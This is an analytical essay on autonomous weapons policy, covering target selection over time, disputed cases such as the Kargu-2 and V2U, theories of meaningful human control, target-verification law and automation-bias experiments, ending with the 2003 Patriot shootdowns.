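Many real attacks would fall somewhere between a missile fired at one cruiser and a Harpy circling over a province. Noah Tan's example in Just Security, in which a drone swarm arrives after the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered, is useful because one can vary its details, mainly the time since the scouts saw the tanks, the area the drones may search, and the description they use to identify targets.

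Suppose an operator selects eight tanks, which then drive off in all directions at up to 30 kilometres an hour across country. The region also contains one other tank of the same model for every 20 square kilometres. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the operator's choice stops determining which tanks the weapon attacks.

| Time since the sighting | Farthest a tank can have gone | Area the eight could be in | Other tanks of that model in the area | Share of matching tanks that the operator selected |
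|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 3 km² | 0.2 on average | 98% |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 16 | 34% |
| 1 hour | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 141 | 5% |

The area grows with the square of the time. After two minutes, a drone that finds a matching tank has almost certainly found one of the eight. After 20 minutes, the delay in Tan's example, about two-thirds of the matching tanks are ones nobody selected. Some of those may be on the drones' own side, since opposing armies sometimes use the same model.

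Restricting the search area limits how many wrong tanks the swarm can hit, but it doesn't necessarily make each hit more likely to be on a selected tank. If the eight selected tanks have spread out evenly and the drones may search only within a kilometre of the original sighting, they will find fewer tanks, but still only about a third will be selected ones. The restriction helps more if the tanks have probably hidden in the nearest wood, because then most of the eight are still close by.

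A broader description makes matters worse. If the drones look for any armoured vehicle, and four times as many other vehicles match, only about one match in nine after 20 minutes is a tank the operator selected. A description loose enough to include tractors would put farmers at risk. But if a reconnaissance drone has followed each of the eight tanks without a break and can point them out to the swarm, the operator's selection is as good after an hour as after a minute.

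An operator has meaningfully selected a tank only if the drone attacks it because it is one of the eight. If the drone attacks it merely because it looks like one of them, the drone is targeting a type of tank, and under the American directive a type is not a specific target group. The distinction makes almost no practical difference at two minutes but a large one at 20. The directive gives no percentage at which a selection lapses.

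However, the U.S. Department of Defense directive applies its limits on time and area to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. On a natural reading, drones that find the ridge empty should request new instructions, or abandon the attack if they can't reach anyone.

Carrying on would not necessarily break the law of war. Enemy tanks are generally lawful targets whether or not an operator singled them out, and after weighing what else the drones might hit, a commander could order them to attack any enemy tank in the valley. But that would be an order for an autonomous attack, which an officer who approved a strike on eight tanks on a ridge has not given.

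### One setting away

Some weapons could belong to either category, depending on how their users set them. South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the border with North Korea. It detects and tracks people who approach, and can demand a password. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University reported that a soldier could fire the gun or it could fire by itself in an automatic mode. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman denied this, saying that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. The project is secret enough that outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

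If the automatic mode exists, the gun is autonomous even when a soldier supervises it. It would also need senior review under the American rules, because the exemption for supervised guns doesn't cover those that select people as targets.

The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril raise a similar problem, though nobody disputes their capabilities. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to attack once an Altius has identified a potential target. If so, users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Both descriptions come from the company, and Just Security warns that contractors often describe their products in whatever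 terms win contracts.

A weapon's capabilities change much more slowly than the rules for its use. Engineers may need years to build a drone that can choose its own targets reliably. Once they have, a commander may be able to remove the requirement for human approval with an order, or an operator with a setting.

Two buyers could put the same drone in different categories. A military service can call its drone semi-autonomous if it intends always to have an operator choose the target, but not if it plans to let the drone attack under supervision. The service would need approval to switch from the first plan to the second, but nothing about the aircraft would physically prevent the switch.

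Crews are also likely to be most tempted to change the setting when the radio link fails, which is when they can see least of what the drone is about to hit.

The setting is also very hard for outsiders to check. An inspector can count missiles, but as Kallenborn told The Verge, a Turkish Kargu-2 drone "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Even footage of a strike may not show whether a person approved it.

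Permission still matters a great deal, because armed forces often don't use all their weapons' capabilities. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had fielded an offensive fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon had not directly denied fielding one. Part of this caution comes from technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected reactions to surroundings, and that part may fade as the weapons improve.

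### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous alleged case of an autonomous attack on people is from Libya's civil war. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used armed drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020. The panel classed some of these as lethal autonomous weapons and wrote that they could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". Some news stories suggested that robots had hunted people by themselves for the first time.

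The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel never said for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. The panel's account also doesn't make clear whether the strikes took place without a link to an operator. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to say what caused the casualties.

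McDonald thought that users could operate the Kargu-2 autonomously, but that outsiders didn't necessarily know whether anyone had. Kallenborn read the panel's report as heavily implying that machine-learning systems were involved. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says that human operators fully carry out its precision strikes. But STM has advertised software on the drone for attacking targets such as vehicles and people. There is good reason to believe that the drone could operate autonomously, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it that way.

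### Russia's V2U

There is more physical evidence for the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, because Ukrainian specialists have examined captured ones. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details on 9 June 2025 and claimed that the drone could use AI to navigate and strike targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treats this as significant "if these reports are true". Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports signs of the drone's use from February 2025. In May a Ukrainian observer, Serhii Flash, put flights at 30 to 50 a day across three parts of the front.

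In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target, and generally needed some communication with the operator. A drone that could work without an operator would therefore be a considerable advance.

Bondar concluded in her April 2026 report for CSIS that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Her best evidence is that V2U drones captured in June and July 2025 had equipment for communicating with an operator, while those captured in October and November had none. Nobody could have approved or stopped a strike by one of the later drones after launch. The drones also carried software that could recognise vehicles, buildings and people.

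Even without a link, the drone may not have chosen its own targets. Its crew might have sent it to a fixed location, or told it to find one particular object, in which case it would resemble a homing missile more than a Harpy. The case for calling it autonomous therefore depends partly on how the drones behaved. Bondar describes a reported incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. If the report is accurate, nobody selected those targets before launch.

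But the incident happened in May, before the version without communications appeared. Drones captured a month or two later still had a link, so an operator might have redirected the group. Bondar thinks the V2Us coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings, but she acknowledges that she inferred this from pictures and observed behaviour. Almost all of the technical evidence also comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, the drone's maker. The later V2U is probably an autonomous weapon, but the captured drones are stronger evidence of that than the alarming story from May.

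### Is the semi-autonomous category a loophole?

Gubrud thinks these cases reveal a flaw in the distinction itself. He argues that the "semi-autonomous" label lets weapons that hunt for targets avoid the Pentagon's senior review. A missile can search for a ship in flight, identify it as the target far from any person, and still be exempt, because an operator may make the selection before the search begins. Gubrud remarks that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the robot in *The Terminator* might qualify as semi-autonomous.

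He would call a weapon autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. If it hits the ship its users wanted to hit, in his view, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." He also worries about what he calls nearly autonomous weapons, which need a person only to say "Go", because engineers could easily modify them to work without that command.

Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a fact that seems to support him. In 2019, almost seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The services may have avoided review by classing hunting weapons as semi-autonomous, or they may not have tried to develop any weapons that needed it. To tell which, one would need to know which projects the services had called semi-autonomous, and why.

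Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz replied that the definition should focus on the decision the human makes. They preferred not to say that a weapon "decides" anything, since this raises murky issues about machine intelligence and free will. They also pointed out that homing weapons date back at least to the Second World War, when Germany had a torpedo, the Wren, that could home on the noise of a ship's propeller. They said the whole discussion is "a lot of fuss for nothing" if the Wren counts as an autonomous weapon.

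This reply also makes sense because a policy can govern intended use and operating procedure. A defence department can tell crews to fire only at isolated ships, limit how long a missile may search, train people to follow these rules and discipline those who don't, even though it can't build an officer's intent into the missile's sensor. A definition that ignored intended use and procedure would include many ordinary guided missiles.

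Gubrud partly accepts this. He doesn't propose banning every existing weapon that meets his definition. He would list the permitted classes, such as supervised defences against incoming munitions, and ban or at least strictly limit weapons that hunt for targets, such as the anti-ship missile.

The 2023 directive addressed one of his complaints. He had asked whether an operator could select a target by type alone, and the department ruled that out. According to Lawfare, the revision also made it clearer which systems need more scrutiny. The directive did not settle how reliably a missile must identify the ship the officer chose.

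Horowitz, who worked on the revision, told NOTUS in 2026 that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). He has a point, since no commander wants a missile that sinks the wrong ship. But a very reliable missile that hunts any ship of a certain class is still autonomous, and its reliability would probably make commanders more willing to use it.

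Scharre and Horowitz are right that policy has to work through people's intentions and procedures, but these are easy to change and hard for others to check. As a partial remedy, Gubrud proposed requiring an accountable operator to act deliberately before each engagement, and requiring the system to keep an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it. In the case of the scattered tanks, such a record could show when the scouts saw the formation, how far the drones could search and what description they were using. An investigator could then work out whether the swarm had been sent after eight particular tanks or after anything that looked like them.

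## What must the person be able to do for control to be meaningful?

Gubrud's encrypted record would show that somebody approved the strike on the eight tanks and when, but not whether that person understood what they were approving or had a real chance to refuse. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for what the record would leave out, and people have argued since 2013 about what it requires.

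Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year, the phrase was a central theme of the Geneva talks. The group held that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal operations, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments could agree with this, probably because it did not specify what control consists of.

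In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who also defended the Pentagon's definitions against Gubrud, pointed out that a person can be in the loop and do no more than push a button by reflex when a light comes on. They proposed three conditions for meaningful control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. And the weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it effectively.

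Later definitions mostly build on this list. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes four recurring elements: training and clear information for the operator, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, thorough testing, and rules on who is accountable for the system from its design to its retirement. Time is an important addition because an abort button doesn't help an operator who has four seconds to act but needs ten to understand the screen.

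### Tracking and tracing

Such lists don't settle every dispute. Some writers think careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough control, while others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that resolving this requires a theory of control. They took one from work on free will, in which philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes someone responsible for an action.

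One starting point is the account of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On their account, a person is responsible for an action only if the mental process behind it responds to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so the process that keeps them indoors does not respond to reasons well enough. The process must also be the person's own, which means they know that it affects the world and that others may judge them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to make it at random.

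This account doesn't require the human mind to be free of ordinary causes, so handing part of a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end human responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and its screens as part of the process through which people act, and apply versions of both requirements to that whole process.

They call their version of responding to reasons **tracking**. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Getting the right answer isn't enough, as they show with an example adapted from the theory of knowledge. A television viewer watches Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and concludes that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year's final too. The viewer's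 belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't *know* that he won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

The philosopher Robert Nozick concluded that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. Applied to a weapon, suppose that M is the system's method of checking whether children are near the target:

- if children were there, M would report children;
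- if no children were there, M would not report any.

A drone that correctly reports an empty street fails this test if it would also have reported the street empty with children in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a similar problem in an image program that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

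The system's behaviour must also change when people's reasons change. If a commander decides that the radar truck is no longer worth the risk to a nearby bridge, the weapon must act accordingly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to cars, contrasts this with engineers' usual idea of control as how strongly an operator's inputs affect the machine. A driver who can't see the road may have excellent control in the engineers' sense, because the car responds to the steering wheel, but has little meaningful control.

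**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one who presses the button. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink and drive. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should find out beforehand whether it will allow the right manoeuvre in an emergency. If the pilot did everything reasonable and the designers had hidden the system's limits, responsibility may lie with the designers, who have a duty to build systems that users can check.

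### One drone strike under both tests

In the radar strike, a drone's software marks a truck as a probable radar vehicle. An operator checks the mark against the live video and a separate intercept of the radar's signal, then selects the truck, and an officer approves the attack. During the 40 seconds the missile takes to arrive, the software keeps scanning for people near the truck, a function testers have checked in villages and markets as well as on empty roads. Three children walk into view, the software alerts the operator, and the operator diverts the missile into a field.

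This strike passes the tracking test because the system would respond to any children who came. It would have passed even if none had come and the missile had destroyed the truck. The strike also passes the tracing test because the operator and the officer know the software's weaknesses, such as missing people under trees, and accept that they will answer for the result.

In another version of this case, the truck, the screen and the approval are the same, but the software learned from pictures in which radar trucks nearly always stood on open ground and civilian trucks on roads. It therefore mostly recognises open ground, and it can't detect people. Its designers assumed that the operator would look for civilians, but the operator assumes that the software has done so. The operator sees a still picture with a box around the truck and the figure "94%", and nobody has explained what that figure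 measures. The officer approves the strike, and the missile destroys a real radar truck without hurting any bystanders.

This strike fails both tests, despite its perfect result. The system might have drawn the same box around a water tanker parked in the same field, and children beside it would not have changed anything the system did. No one understood the whole arrangement well enough for the strike to be traced to them. Someone may still deserve blame for buying the system, but who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death is a separate dispute.

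In both versions, a person selected the target and an officer approved the attack, so both weapons are semi-autonomous. An approval step therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful control. On this account, it may not be necessary either. The relevant reasons can be those of designers, planners or legislators, so a weapon that chooses its own targets could be under meaningful control if it responded well enough to their reasons and somebody understood it. People who demand a human decision shortly before every attack reject that conclusion.

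The theory requires the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. This leaves a gap, which its proponents acknowledge, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliable the response has to be. A system can also be under meaningful human control while pursuing a bad goal. For example, a careful, well-informed officer who uses an excellent drone to attack a hospital is in control and responsible for the attack, but the attack is still wrong.

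### "Appropriate" judgement in Washington

The US Department of Defense uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its directive and avoids the word "control". It left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, quoted in a Congressional Research Service primer, the US government explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. The Research Service adds that the phrase requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't require manual control.

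A rule that gave an officer half a minute to think before each shot would be modest for an attack in a town, but it would leave a ship relying on Phalanx no time to shoot down an incoming missile. People can also exercise judgement before launching a weapon that nobody can direct afterwards. A commander launching a Harpy drone, for example, can study the map and check for civilian radars first.

Because the rule is flexible, it is almost never possible to show that an official has broken it. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The word "appropriate" is open to the same criticism, and the department that applies it also wants the weapon.

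### "Control and human judgement" in Geneva

The CCW expert group's drafts dropped "meaningful" and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some people were unhappy with the change. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's last session whose title mentions the retreat from "meaningful".

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations whether the new phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. By June 2026 the draft largely allowed this. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the text as stating that upholding the law required human judgement and control, but that this did not imply constant, direct control. The right level would depend on the operational context and on what the weapon could do.

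The requirement became paragraph 36 of the draft report, with four practical measures attached. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group in particular to keep the safeguards that only a human should be able to change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and that people should be able to deactivate it. The June draft also called for a responsible chain of command to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended this level of detail and argued that human control is meaningful only if the weapon is predictable and has been tested in realistic and varied surroundings.

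Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" to apply to both "control" and "judgment". Just before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", a phrase that could leave room for control by software.

Turkey's statement, in the United Nations transcript, shows that the requirement might change little. The delegate said that these words set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood one of the four measures to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. On that reading, a commander who sets a Harpy's search area and its library of radar signals has probably met the requirement.

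The drafting history gives some support to the opposite view. Reaching Critical Will notes that the chair moved the requirement from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to these weapons. According to Sari, the chair described it as necessary to ensure compliance with the law, rather than as an obligation the law already contained. Governments can hold both views of a non-binding report, but they would have to choose between them in a treaty.

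Sari finds a deeper ambiguity in the text. It could mean that any division of work between people and machines is acceptable if the resulting attacks are lawful, or that people must always do certain tasks themselves and only the rest varies with the context. Several delegations complained that the notion was too vague and that governments understood it differently. Campaigners would at least make the user's knowledge a fixed requirement. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key part of meaningful human control, which comes close to the tracing test.

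### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, think it is a mistake to speak of control at all. They find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then limit its autonomy so that somebody can control it. They would speak instead of "meaningful human command".

Meaningful human command is modeled on mission command, a style of leadership that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the general method and the intended result, sets limits on risk, and lets subordinates work out the details. A captain whose radio has failed can still act sensibly because she knows what the colonel wanted. A drone would have a similar place in the hierarchy and act by itself within the commander's stated intent.

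The main argument for it is that an enemy will jam radio links, so a weapon that needs constant supervision may become useless just when its owners need it. Direct control is also slower, and armed forces buy autonomous systems for their speed. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to the researcher Kate Devitt, whose 2023 version was more cautious. Devitt proposed instructions modelled on the advance directives in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. People would specify in advance which bounded actions the system could take in a range of situations.

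The comparison with human subordinates is the weak part of the newer proposal, as the paper's own evidence shows. Hepworth and colleagues list principles of mission command from Western armies and ask whether each can apply to a machine. They answer yes for risk acceptance and competence, "Yes and No" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative, and "No" for mutual trust, on which the whole practice depends. Unlike a machine, a captain can also recognise that an order is unlawful and refuse it, or stand trial for carrying it out.

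Hepworth and colleagues also write that it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use today, which overlooks the Harpy. Their proposal is closer to the tracking test than its new name suggests, because a drone that acted within its commander's intent, including the intent to spare civilians, would be responding to human reasons. The two approaches differ mostly in emphasis. Hepworth and colleagues start from what the commander wants to delegate, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from what people must understand before they may delegate it.

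### What the law requires people to verify

The law of armed conflict contains no general duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control. It does contain a more specific one. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or order it must make every feasible check that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty of target verification into four parts:

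- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
- judging how reliable that information is;
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the thing described is a military objective that the law allows them to attack;
- fixing the individual target, or confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other three steps were about.

Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but knowing that doesn't help anyone determine whether the shape on the screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular object, and the case law supports this. In the *Dragomir Milošević* case, about attacks on Sarajevo, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to decide whether attacks were lawful based on the character of the whole zone where they took place.

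The duty is to make an effort, so an honest mistake doesn't necessarily breach it. Armed forces disagree about how sure they need to be. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The British manual requires forces to treat a possible civilian as a civilian only where the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks a single threshold is a mistake because the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would do.

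The duty also lasts until the attack begins. Under Danish and Norwegian rules, having the target on an approved list isn't enough to fulfil this duty. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit using it moves elsewhere.

### Two weapons that find their own targets

If an officer fires a missile at one particular radar, people can do all four parts before launch: find the radar, check their sources, decide that it is a lawful target and choose it over others. The missile's seeker only improves the aim. Their information has to be current, and information about tanks that had scattered from a ridge would soon be out of date.

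Sari compares two configurations in which people choose only the kind of target. One is modelled on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In the SPICE-250's standard use, a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, so it falls in the same category as the missile. Sari instead imagines a version that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions nobody knows at launch.

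| Part of verification | Missile fired at one chosen radar | Harpy searching an area | SPICE-250 type searching for two kinds of vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People | People choose the area; the weapon detects signals | People choose the area; the weapon detects vehicles |
| Judging reliability | People | People set the required confidence; the weapon applies it | People set the required confidence; the weapon applies it |
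| Legal characterisation | People, for this radar | People, for hostile radars as a class | People, for each class of vehicle |
| Fixing the individual target | People | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks and tracks targets |

The bottom row shows why nobody can complete the duty before launching a weapon that finds its own targets. The operator can decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, but can't confirm that the particular radar the weapon will attack is one, because the weapon hasn't selected it yet. If the operator had selected the radar, the weapon would not be autonomous.

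The Harpy still does a fairly small share of the work. It recognises a radar by its hostile signal, which is also what makes the radar a target. It dives at once, leaving little time for the facts to change, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The imagined SPICE-250 relies on learned visual features that only tend to accompany the legally important ones, just as the wolf detector relied on snow. It must also track a vehicle from detection to impact. If it kept adjusting its own target profiles, it might begin to change the legal category as well as apply it.

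Weighing expected civilian harm against a target's military value also has to wait until someone knows which target it is and what is near it. Sari sees three ways to handle this after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which is slow and needs a working link. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or its designers can make it abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful. Avoiding every risk to civilian property would be even harder.

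### The Red Cross's answer: verify before activation

The Red Cross reaches a different conclusion, starting from the principle that people, not machines, must make the judgements the law requires. Machines may perform technical tasks, but a person who understands the context must decide whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, that person must decide before the weapon is activated, and must be satisfied that whatever it eventually strikes will be a military objective at that moment, allowing for foreseeable changes.

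This is why the organisation wants limits on area, duration and types of target. Its August working paper asked governments to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank will still be a military object in three hours, but a bus that soldiers have borrowed may be back in civilian use. An earlier draft of the Geneva text contained this restriction, but the group had removed it.

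Sari objects that no autonomous weapon could meet the Red Cross's requirement that only a person verify a target, because the individual target doesn't exist as a target until after activation. On that rule, he argues, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. A few scholars accept this conclusion, but the Red Cross and most governments don't. Sari would therefore drop the absolute rule. The treaty specifies who must ensure verification, but in his view it doesn't forbid them to use a machine for any part of it. He also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, since matching a signal to a stored profile is both.

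Sari thinks that if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. He would allow full delegation only if the machine can meet the legal standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

Sari is more convincing about the wording of the treaty, and the Red Cross is more convincing about what a cautious commander should do. Their answers are nearly the same for a Harpy sent over open desert for twenty minutes, because almost anything that triggers the weapon will be a hostile radar. They disagree about launching over a town. The Red Cross would say that no one should launch, because no one can responsibly judge all the possible strikes in advance. Sari would ask how well the weapon distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones, and what it does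 when the identification is uncertain. Sari's approach makes lawfulness depend heavily on test results, which outsiders seldom see.

A semi-autonomous weapon avoids this dispute because a person selects the target and can complete all four parts before launch, but the person still has to do them. Suppose an officer approves the radar truck because the software has labelled it "radar truck, 94%". The software gathered the information and judged its reliability, and the officer has only added that radar trucks are lawful targets. Danish rules call for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. An officer who checked the label against raw video or an intercepted signal would come closer to verifying the target. Experimenters can measure whether operators make such checks when a machine has already given them an answer.

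## How well do people check what a machine recommends?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an operator selects a water tanker because the software labelled it a radar truck. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the operator overlooks children near the truck because the software didn't mark them. A person who approves strikes can prevent either mistake only by looking at something besides the software's output.

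### Students in a simulated cockpit

Some of the clearest experiments date from the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could check the aid against them.

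The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none of them.

On average, these students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently know that a machine makes mistakes and still not check the output in front of them.

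The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have lowered their overall score once it failed on more than about one event in five. Counting correct responses is a fair way to score button presses but would be a poor way to score air strikes, because finding an extra rocket launcher doesn't make up for killing a family by mistake.

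Competition for attention explains much of this. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent about automation when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices. Skitka's students had a joystick to operate, and a drone operator may have several video feeds, a radio and a commander pressing for a decision.

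### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Two later experiments used a military task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then usually recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their own answer or switch.

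When given AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more trusting than none at all. But switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because on average they got only 2.65 of five practice pictures right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

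Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

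The cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was likely to be. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested. The young civilians switched almost equally often in both cases.

This is the best evidence so far that military training might protect people from automation bias, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and chatbots had become familiar in between. Cadets are also not yet officers, and they were identifying drawings for a tiny amount of course credit. The experiment didn't measure omission errors either, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

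Whether people form their own judgment before seeing the advice may matter even more. Skitka's students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, far more than either group in the aircraft experiment. One likely reason is that the aircraft participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the students got the instruction first. An officer approving a strike is usually in the students' position, because the software has already marked a target.

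The evidence on language models as advisers comes from civilian tasks. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. A model's answers made people 10% more accurate. But when the experimenters made those answers as likely to be wrong as right, people using the model were 4% less accurate than the model alone. In another 2025 study, by Alufaisan and colleagues, people tended to overestimate a model's accuracy when it explained its answer. If officers react the same way, a fluent explanation of why a truck must be a radar vehicle could mislead them more than a label alone.

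### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries twice shot down an allied aircraft while people were in charge of the system, killing three airmen in total.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that as the aircraft began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the Patriot crew's screen, it appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for answering had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

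The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

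US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This finding is disturbing because it means a crew could do what the Army had taught them and still kill two allies.

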